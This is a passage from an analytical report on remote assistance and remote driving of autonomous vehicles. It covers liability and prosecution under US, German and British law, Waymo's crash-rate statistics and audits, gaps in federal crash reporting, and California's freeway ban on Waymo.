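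Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. If a person at a desk is responsible for stopping the vehicle before it hits someone, it therefore does not qualify, even if that person never touches a control. A company that relies on such monitoring to make up for an unreliable ADS cannot benefit from the self-driving rules.

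The Act also makes it an offense for companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information. The penalties are heavier if a death or serious injury follows, and senior managers can also be guilty. Much of the Act needs further regulations before it can take effect. In June 2025, the government said it planned to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

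Remote driving lies mostly outside the Act. In its 2023 advice to the government, the Law Commission found that British law did not expressly prohibit remote driving but left much uncertain. The Commission recommended an immediate ban on driving from beyond line of sight with nobody in the car, except by companies that obtained special permission based on a safety case. In the longer term, it wanted a licensing system for remote driving companies. It also recommended a ban on remote driving from abroad, because British police and courts would struggle to enforce the law against someone in another country.

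Parliament did not include that licensing system in the 2024 Act. A remote driver in Britain therefore has to rely on general traffic law, under which courts treat whoever controls a vehicle's movement and direction as its driver. A person at a driving station would almost certainly count as the driver.

| | Is an assistance agent the driver? | Is a remote driver the driver? | Who pays an injured person? |
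|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Probably | A company or person at fault, or the maker of a defective product |
| Nevada | Does not arise at Vay, whose cars have no ADS | Yes, under the ordinary definition | The remote driver and their employer, if the driver was negligent |
| Texas | No; the owner of the ADS is the operator for traffic law | Probably, unless the ADS still counts as engaged | A company or person at fault, or the maker of a defective product |
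| Germany | No; the agent performs technical supervision | Yes | The keeper, without proof of fault |
| Britain | No | Yes, under the ordinary test | The insurer, if an authorized car was driving itself; otherwise whoever was at fault |

### Proposals in the US Congress

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, and the states license drivers and decide most questions of liability. Remote staff fit awkwardly into this division because a state can treat an agent as a kind of driver and require a license, while a company can argue that the agent is part of the vehicle's safety system and that only NHTSA should regulate it.

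On March 31, 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a federal bill setting standards for where remote assistance agents work, their qualifications and the latency of their connections. The bill would also require companies to report on their use of remote assistance. On the same day, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices.

A latency standard would be the hardest part of the bill to write because research is lacking on how much delay is dangerous. Reporting requirements would be easier to justify because the companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles receive help. But none of the announced subjects covers who pays after a crash, so under the bill as he described it, an injured person would still depend on state law.

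Other federal proposals focus on vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, introduced in the House in February, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for vehicles with an ADS. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, introduced in 2025, would allow driverless trucks to cross state lines with nobody on board. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

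### A cyclist and a wrong answer

Suppose a car with an ADS stops at roadworks where barriers have closed one lane to cars, though cyclists can still use it. The ADS prompts an assistance agent to confirm whether the lane is open, and the agent mistakenly answers yes. The car pulls into the lane and a cyclist appears from behind an excavator. The ADS brakes too late, and the cyclist breaks a leg.

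In most American states, the cyclist would start with a negligence claim, which requires proof that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The cyclist could sue the agent, but the agent's employer is a better defendant because it is legally responsible for employees' mistakes and has insurance. If an outside vendor employs the agent, the cyclist would probably sue both the vendor and the robotaxi company that supervises the work.

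The company may also have been negligent itself, for example by giving the agent too little training or too many requests to handle. The question could also have been badly worded, since "Is this lane open?" doesn't specify who the lane is open to.

A separate claim would treat the ADS as a defective product. The cyclist's lawyer could argue that the system gave the agent's answer too much weight, or that it entered a lane it had doubts about too quickly to stop for someone hidden behind a machine. If the company had promised that its cars would reject unsafe advice, the lawyer might use that promise against it. In defending itself, the company would support the negligence claim if it blamed the agent and the defect claim if it blamed the ADS.

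A company that both builds the ADS and employs the agent may pay in either case. The dispute becomes more serious when separate firms do these jobs. If Nuro supplied the ADS and another company the agents, each would have a reason to blame the other, and the cyclist might wait years for the result.

The most important evidence would be the exchange between the car and the agent. A court would want to know what the question was, which images the agent saw, how long the agent took to answer, and how the answer changed the car's estimate of whether the lane was open. It would also need to know whether the car would have entered the lane without the answer, because in that case the answer did not cause the crash.

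Video from the street can't show any of this. When police issue a notice of noncompliance, California's DMV can request the car's video and records of its speed, distance from other objects, and steering and braking commands, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation. Those records show the car's movements but not the agent's part in them. The DMV can separately ask a manufacturer for information about an incident, and a lawyer for the cyclist could seek the records through the court.

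In Germany and Britain, the cyclist would not need to settle these questions before being paid. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable even if the keeper was not at fault. In Britain, once such cars are authorized, the insurer pays first for a crash caused by a car driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

### The same cyclist and a remote driver who brakes late

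In the second version, a remote driver is taking an empty car past the same roadworks at 25 miles per hour when the cyclist rides out from behind the excavator. The picture takes 0.2 seconds to reach the driver, who needs 1.4 seconds to brake. The command takes another 0.1 seconds to reach the car, so the car brakes 1.7 seconds after the cyclist appears.

Whether the driver's slowness caused the crash depends on how far away the cyclist was. Suppose an attentive driver would have reacted in one second, and the car brakes at 6.5 meters per second squared. It then needs 9.6 meters to stop after the brakes begin to work, plus the distance it covers during the delays:

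- The actual remote driver needs 19.0 + 9.6 = 28.6 meters.
- An attentive remote driver needs 14.5 + 9.6 = 24.1 meters.
- An attentive driver inside the car needs 11.2 + 9.6 = 20.8 meters.

If the cyclist was 26 meters away, an attentive remote driver would have stopped in time, so the driver's slow reaction caused the collision. At 22 meters, even an attentive remote driver would have hit the cyclist because of the delay on the link, but someone in the car would not have. The company chose to drive at 25 miles per hour with that delay. At 18 meters, nobody could have stopped in time, although a quicker driver would have hit the cyclist at a lower speed. The company might still be at fault for letting the car pass a hidden area so fast.

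A difference of a few meters can therefore move much of the blame from the driver to the company. To measure that difference, investigators need recordings from both the car and the station, with clocks that agree to within a few hundredths of a second. A recording from the car alone would make the driver seem slower to react than they were, because it would show the cyclist 0.2 seconds before the driver could have seen them.

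In Nevada, the employer would have to pay for the driver's negligence in the 26-meter case. In the 22-meter case, the cyclist could claim directly against the employer for an unsafe system. A court could reduce the payment if the cyclist was partly to blame, and a cyclist who was more than half to blame would get nothing. In Germany, the keeper would pay in both cases. In Britain, the cyclist would have to prove fault, because the car wasn't driving itself and so the rule that the insurer pays first wouldn't apply. The Law Commission considered this unsatisfactory and recommended that victims of remote driving receive compensation without having to prove fault.

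### Who could face prosecution

A remote driver and a remote assistance agent who are equally inattentive could face very different consequences for injuring a cyclist. A driver who brakes late because they were looking at a phone could face the same charges as any careless motorist. An agent who gives the vehicle a wrong answer generally could not, because traffic offenses apply to drivers. A prosecutor would have to charge the agent with a more general crime, such as one that punishes extreme carelessness, and an honest mistake about a lane would not be enough.

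American prosecutors have so far found it easier to charge a person than a company for driving. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

Cruise faced criminal penalties for what it told the authorities. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged them for 20 feet. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation, Cruise lost its permit after claims that it had paused the video before it showed the dragging. In 2024, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Britain's offenses for false safety information target the same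 kind of conduct.

### When the network fails

Now suppose the remote driver is attentive, but the video freezes one second before the cyclist appears. The driver still sees an empty lane. The car detects the failure and starts to brake by itself, but hits the cyclist before it can stop.

The Law Commission said that a remote driver should not be criminally liable for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection or faulty equipment, and that the company running the service should be responsible for those. This seems right, since punishing the driver would not prevent another failure. The company selects the network, the route, the speed limit and the delay at which the car stops itself. The driver may not know that anything is wrong, since few participants in Jernberg and Andersson's experiments noticed a slower connection.

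But the exception should not cover everything that happens during a network failure. A driver who sees a weak-signal warning and continues at 25 miles per hour has made a choice, much like a motorist who ignores a brake warning light. If the company disciplines drivers for stopping too often, it shares the blame for that choice. A fair rule would hold drivers responsible for their attention, speed and decision to continue after a warning. Applying it would again require a record of what the station displayed.

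Compensation for the cyclist is a separate matter. In Germany, the remote driver could avoid paying by proving they were not at fault, but the keeper would still have to pay. The keeper's main defense is an extraordinary outside event, and a dropped mobile connection is probably too ordinary and foreseeable to count.

A cyclist in Las Vegas would be in a weaker position. They would need to show that Vay was careless, perhaps because it knew of poor coverage on that street, or that some part of the system was defective. The mobile network operator would be hard to hold liable, since it has no contract with the cyclist and never promised to carry a car's brake commands without interruption. If Vay had tested the route, used several networks and set a sensible threshold, the cyclist might recover money only from their own insurer.

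California's new law makes some allowance for network failures. From July 2028, companies must have enough communications capacity and staff to respond immediately when someone requests remote help. The duty doesn't apply if a wider telecommunications failure outside the manufacturer's direct control has cut off the car, according to GovBuddy. A judge who sets a penalty for a company's slow response to a stranded car may also consider circumstances beyond its reasonable control. Neither provision excuses a company from paying a person its car has injured. People in San Francisco have twice lost cell service while Waymos stood in the road, so a company would also find it hard to argue that it could not have expected this to happen again.

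The assisted car at the roadworks, by contrast, can wait for its answer if the network fails. If the connection returns a minute later and the ADS acts on an answer that is no longer true, the agent has done nothing wrong. The claim is against the company that designed the system, because it should not have accepted expired advice.

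## Which safety claims each model supports

A claim that a service is safe concerns how often it crashes over millions of miles, whereas a lawsuit deals with one crash. Some companies have much more evidence for such safety claims than others.

### What the companies claim

| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is safe without remote help | All seven companies that answered Markey | Crashes and dangerous stops while no agent can respond |
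| Bad advice does no harm | All seven | Tests in which agents deliberately give wrong answers |
| The fleet crashes less often than human drivers | Waymo | Crashes per mile, compared with people on similar roads |
| Sober, qualified remote drivers who can't speed are safer than ordinary drivers | Vay, by implication | Crashes per remotely driven mile, with the same comparison |

In the letters published with Interiano's, Tesla says its ADS is designed to drive safely "in both common and uncommon scenarios" without remote assistance. Zoox says its ADS can operate fully without a connection to its tacticians and can pull over by itself.

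These statements describe what engineers intended. The San Francisco power outage came closest to testing them in public, because agents could not keep up with requests. Many cars stopped and waited, which was safe for anyone inside but delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Whether the cars passed the test depends on whether "safe" includes the effects of where they stop.

On its safety data page, Waymo calls remote assistance "part of the reason Waymo has been able to scale its operations safely". This suggests that assistance contributes to safety, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that a car can avoid a collision without an agent.

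A simulation supports that narrower claim. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its ADS. The ADS avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. A remote agent who needs several seconds to answer could hardly have helped in the moments before these crashes.

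The claim that a vehicle stays safe when a remote assistant gives it bad advice has the weakest support. No company has published a test in which assistants deliberately gave wrong answers, and the school bus case in Austin is evidence against the claim.

### Waymo's crash record

In February 2026, Waymo told Markey that across 127 million driverless miles, its cars had been in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Those miles ran through September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). The reduction has grown with each later update, including those Waymo published in March and in June (Waymo, 2026).

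| Update | Driverless miles | Reduction in serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Data through September 2025 | 127 million | 90% |
| Published in March 2026 | 170 million | 92% |
| Data through March 2026 | 220 million | 94% |
| Data through June 2026 | 271 million | 95% |

The newest figures cover Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. This implies about three serious crashes instead of 58.

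With only three serious crashes, chance could have a large effect on the result. The 95% confidence interval for the count runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between about 85% and 99%. Each additional serious crash would lower the published reduction by nearly two percentage points, and the rise from 90% to 95% may be partly due to chance. The count could also rise later, because Waymo relies on police reports to identify serious injuries and lists a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

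The figures for injuries of any severity are based on many more crashes. Waymo's cars were in about 183 such crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected at the human rate, a reduction of 82%. The reduction was 93% for crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% for those that injured cyclists and 82% for those that injured motorcyclists.

### How Waymo calculates the human rate

Waymo compares its cars with passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates, using police crash reports and official mileage estimates. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so Waymo weights each area by how much its cars drive there.

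It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The rate per driver is the right one to compare with a robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

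Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it raises the rate for human drivers to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own cars. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

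Other differences are harder to remove. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage estimates are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. Its cars also sometimes travel empty, so a crash can't injure anyone inside. Empty trips probably explain only a small part of the result, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%.

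The comparison leaves out some kinds of harm. To match police data, Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, the crash doesn't count against Waymo. A delayed ambulance doesn't count either, and neither does an illegal pass of a school bus that injures nobody.

### Criticism and an independent study

Streetsblog USA (2026) objected that human driving is far too low a standard. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a car can beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says that it measures the change from today's traffic, and that nobody has the local mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate for sober drivers alone.

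Human drivers also tend to have older cars with fewer safety features, but this seems to explain little of the difference in injury claims. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, described on Waymo's safety page, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

Analysts also note that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results are therefore weak evidence of how safe the cars would be on rural roads. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful one.

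The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American insurers. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard.

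Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result. If police there record fewer minor crashes, human drivers look safer than they are. This is plausible because Waymo's own comparison, which counts only injury crashes, shows a 90% reduction there.

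Rear-end collisions are one of Waymo's weaker categories. Its cars were in 88 that caused injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected at the human rate. Another driver probably hit the Waymo in most of them, since Streetsblog USA reports that in the IIHS study, Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. A car that stops in a lane to wait for an agent's answer could be hit this way, but the published data don't show how many of the 88 crashes happened during such a stop.

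### One crash rate for cars and agents together

Waymo's crash record measures how safe its cars are with remote assistance available. It can't show how safe they would be without remote agents, or how safe they are while agents are helping.

Waymo's overall injury crash rate could be low even if the rate during remote assistance were high. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents assist during 1% of Waymo's miles and that injury crashes are 10 times as frequent in those miles as in the others. The overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would then combine a rate of 0.61 without assistance and 6.1 with it. The rate with assistance would be well above the human rate of 3.77, but the fleet's overall rate would still be 82% below it.

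Remote agents might prevent crashes by keeping cars out of closed lanes, in which case the cars would crash more often without them. Even a high crash rate during assistance would not prove that agents cause crashes, because cars request help in difficult places.

The ADS is probably the main reason for the low crash rate. Avoiding a collision often requires a response in less than a second, and Waymo says it doesn't design requests to remote assistants for that purpose. But this is an inference from how the system works, and the crash figures don't demonstrate it.

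Waymo could examine the question directly by using its logs to compare crash rates during sessions, shortly after them and at other times on similar streets, but it withheld detailed incident records from Markey. Zoox told him that its public crash reports would mention any role its tacticians had played. Those details would help explain individual crashes, but calculating a crash rate would also require the number of sessions.

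The combined figure may be more useful to a passenger or pedestrian. It fits Koopman's test of whether car and agent are acceptably safe together, and Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars and agents have met that test on surface streets. That record is weaker evidence about a much larger fleet with fewer agents per car. It also doesn't show that other companies' services are safe, because their vehicles, agents and tools are different.

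### What auditors checked at Waymo and Vay

TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's remote assistance program covers some things that crash figures don't measure. Waymo (2025) says the auditors reviewed its training and working practices, spent several days at a remote assistance site, and confirmed that its policies and practices followed the industry's 2023 best practice.

An audit of this kind can confirm that a company trains its agents as it says. Waymo doesn't report that the auditors measured how often agents gave wrong answers, how often cars rejected them or how many requests the staff could handle at once. Waymo announced the audit in November 2025, about a month before the San Francisco outage overwhelmed its agents. The audit may have been accurate about ordinary procedures but missed the limit on how many requests the agents could handle.

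TÜV SÜD separately audited how Waymo manages its safety case. The auditors reviewed policies and interviewed employees to see whether the company followed its own process. They confirmed that the program met an industry best practice and an international standard. The audit is evidence that Waymo builds its safety case carefully, but it is not an independent finding that the cars are safe.

Vay's 2022 assessment, also by TÜV SÜD, was more technical.

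| | Waymo's remote assistance, 2025 | Vay's remote driving, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessors examined | Training, working practices, cybersecurity and whether the work counted as assistance | Risk analyses, safety documents, driving functions and the link between car and station |
| What they compared it with | The industry's best practice for remote assistance | Requirements for functional safety and cybersecurity |
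| What the company's account doesn't report | Rates of wrong answers and rejected advice, or capacity during a surge | Crash rates in daily service |

The difference in scope suits the two models, since a remotely driven car depends much more on its link than a remotely assisted one does. But neither assessment supports a claim about how safe the service is compared with ordinary driving.

### Vay's claim about its drivers

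Thomas von der Ohe, Vay's chief executive, told 105.7 Maxima, "Our remote drivers can't speed." He added that drunk driving isn't a problem because the company's highly qualified drivers work in one central place.

Each of these points is reasonable. An office supervisor is more likely to notice a drunk employee than anyone is to notice a drunk motorist at home. A speed cap also works on every trip, whatever the driver's mood. A fixed cap of 26 miles per hour would still let a driver speed through a 15-mile-per-hour school zone, but a cap that followed the posted limit would prevent this.

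But removing some causes of crashes doesn't show that the total is lower, because remote driving adds delay, a narrower view and the possibility of losing the connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sobriety and speed limits prevent 30% of ordinary drivers' crashes. The remaining 70% would have to increase by only 43% for remote driving to cancel the whole benefit:

0.70 × 1.43 = 1.00

Experiments show that latency can make driving worse, but they don't show how much it raises the crash rate of trained professionals on the streets where Vay operates.

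The right comparison also depends on the question. To learn whether Vay's deliveries are safer than ordinary traffic, researchers would compare them with all drivers on the same streets. To isolate the effect of driving remotely, they would compare the deliveries with trips by the same professionals on the same routes, driving from inside the car. Vay could do well in the first comparison and badly in the second if careful hiring made up for the disadvantages of driving through a screen.

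### How many miles without a crash are enough

A short record without crashes is weak evidence of safety. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996 ÷ n, or about 3 ÷ n

If a company's remote drivers have covered 200,000 miles without a crash, the upper bound on their crash rate is 3 ÷ 200,000, or 15 crashes per million miles. That record is consistent with a rate more than three times the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study. Drivers who crashed at the human rate would have a 44% chance of completing 200,000 miles without a crash, and drivers who crashed twice as often would have a 20% chance.

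The company would need about 740,000 miles without a crash to show that its rate was below 4.06, and about 2.3 million to show that it was below Waymo's 1.28. A single crash would raise both requirements.

Vay had probably not driven that far by April 2026. It had recorded more than 60,000 rentals, and its average delivery was probably no longer than 4.3 miles. If every rental had included both a delivery and a collection of that length, its remote drivers would have covered about 516,000 miles. Even with no crashes, the upper bound on the crash rate would be 5.8 per million miles. The true distance is probably much shorter, because many customers pick up or park the cars themselves.

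Waymo's results by city show the same effect. It reports no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so its data show a 100% reduction in each city.

| City | Miles without a serious-injury crash | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

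The Los Angeles record clearly rules out the human rate. Atlanta's record can't yet do so, although it has the same number of crashes, and Austin's is borderline. Waymo's method is somewhat stricter because it allows for error in both directions, which raises the bound for a record without crashes to about 3.7 ÷ n. Under that method, Austin's record would narrowly fail to rule out the human rate.

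The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same. A new software release, a new driving station or a different group of drivers can change the crash rate of every car at once. Miles driven before the change are then weaker evidence of the current crash rate, however many there are.

### Crashes that federal reports may miss

Outsiders can study Waymo's crashes largely because of a federal order. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes in which an ADS or a Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before impact until the crash ended. Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those involving a death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. They report less serious ADS crashes monthly.

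A remotely driven car with no automated driving system (ADS) generally falls outside NHTSA's crash-reporting order, because the person at the remote station is driving and the equipment that carries the commands is not a driving automation system. If such a car crashed with a Level 2 feature engaged, the crash could be reportable, but only by a company that NHTSA had named and that had made the vehicle or the feature. Operators have a separate reporting duty, which covers only vehicles with an ADS.

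Waymo has to report a crash even if one of its cars hits a pole and is only slightly damaged, but this order doesn't require a report when a remotely driven car with no automation engaged hits a pedestrian. Police and insurers may have records of such a crash, but those records might not show that the driver was in an office. So if a company such as Vay didn't appear in the federal data, it might still have had crashes.

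The 30-second rule also affects cars that have an ADS, and it may explain why Tesla reported its system as "verified engaged" in crashes while an employee was steering. If an employee drove for a minute with the ADS off and then hit a fence, the order would not require a report. The five known crashes of remotely driven Teslas could therefore be an undercount.

Even complete crash reports would not be enough to calculate a crash rate, because the order doesn't require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. IIHS had crash reports from Cruise, Zoox and others but could not calculate their rates without mileage data. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

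NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding safety defects rather than a tool for such comparisons. NHTSA decided to keep the current requirements and rejected a suggestion that companies report near misses, because of the extra work. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to propose changes. A fair comparison of remote assistance and remote driving would need reports from both, along with the miles driven under each.

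### Freeway work zones and California's ban

California's order against Waymo in November 2026 shows that a fleet with a good average safety record can still do badly in a particular situation. On November 5, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV banned the company's driverless cars from all California freeways, effective November 11.

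This problem had occurred before. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after its cars entered freeway construction zones. It recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. The DMV said the new incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the changes Waymo had made since May. After the ban, Waymo paused freeway rides in every city it serves.

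None of this would have lowered Waymo's 95% figure. The company compares crash rates only on surface streets because it has driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison. It also says the encounters on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have counted as crashes on any road. A car that enters a work zone can put workers in serious danger without hitting anyone.

Three cars entering the same closure also suggests a shared cause, such as the same software or map. This weakens the assumption that crashes happen independently. Other drivers usually don't repeat one driver's mistake, but cars with the same software may all make the same mistake wherever the same conditions occur.

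Remote assistance could have played a part, since Waymo gives an unusual pattern of cones as an example of when a car requests help. An agent might have given a wrong answer, or the cars might never have requested help because they did not recognize the closure. Neither the DMV nor Waymo mentions assistance in the statements Popa quotes, so those statements support neither explanation.

Better training or clearer questions could reduce wrong answers from remote assistants, but they wouldn't fix a car's failure to recognize that it needs help. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, which more miles on surface streets would not show.
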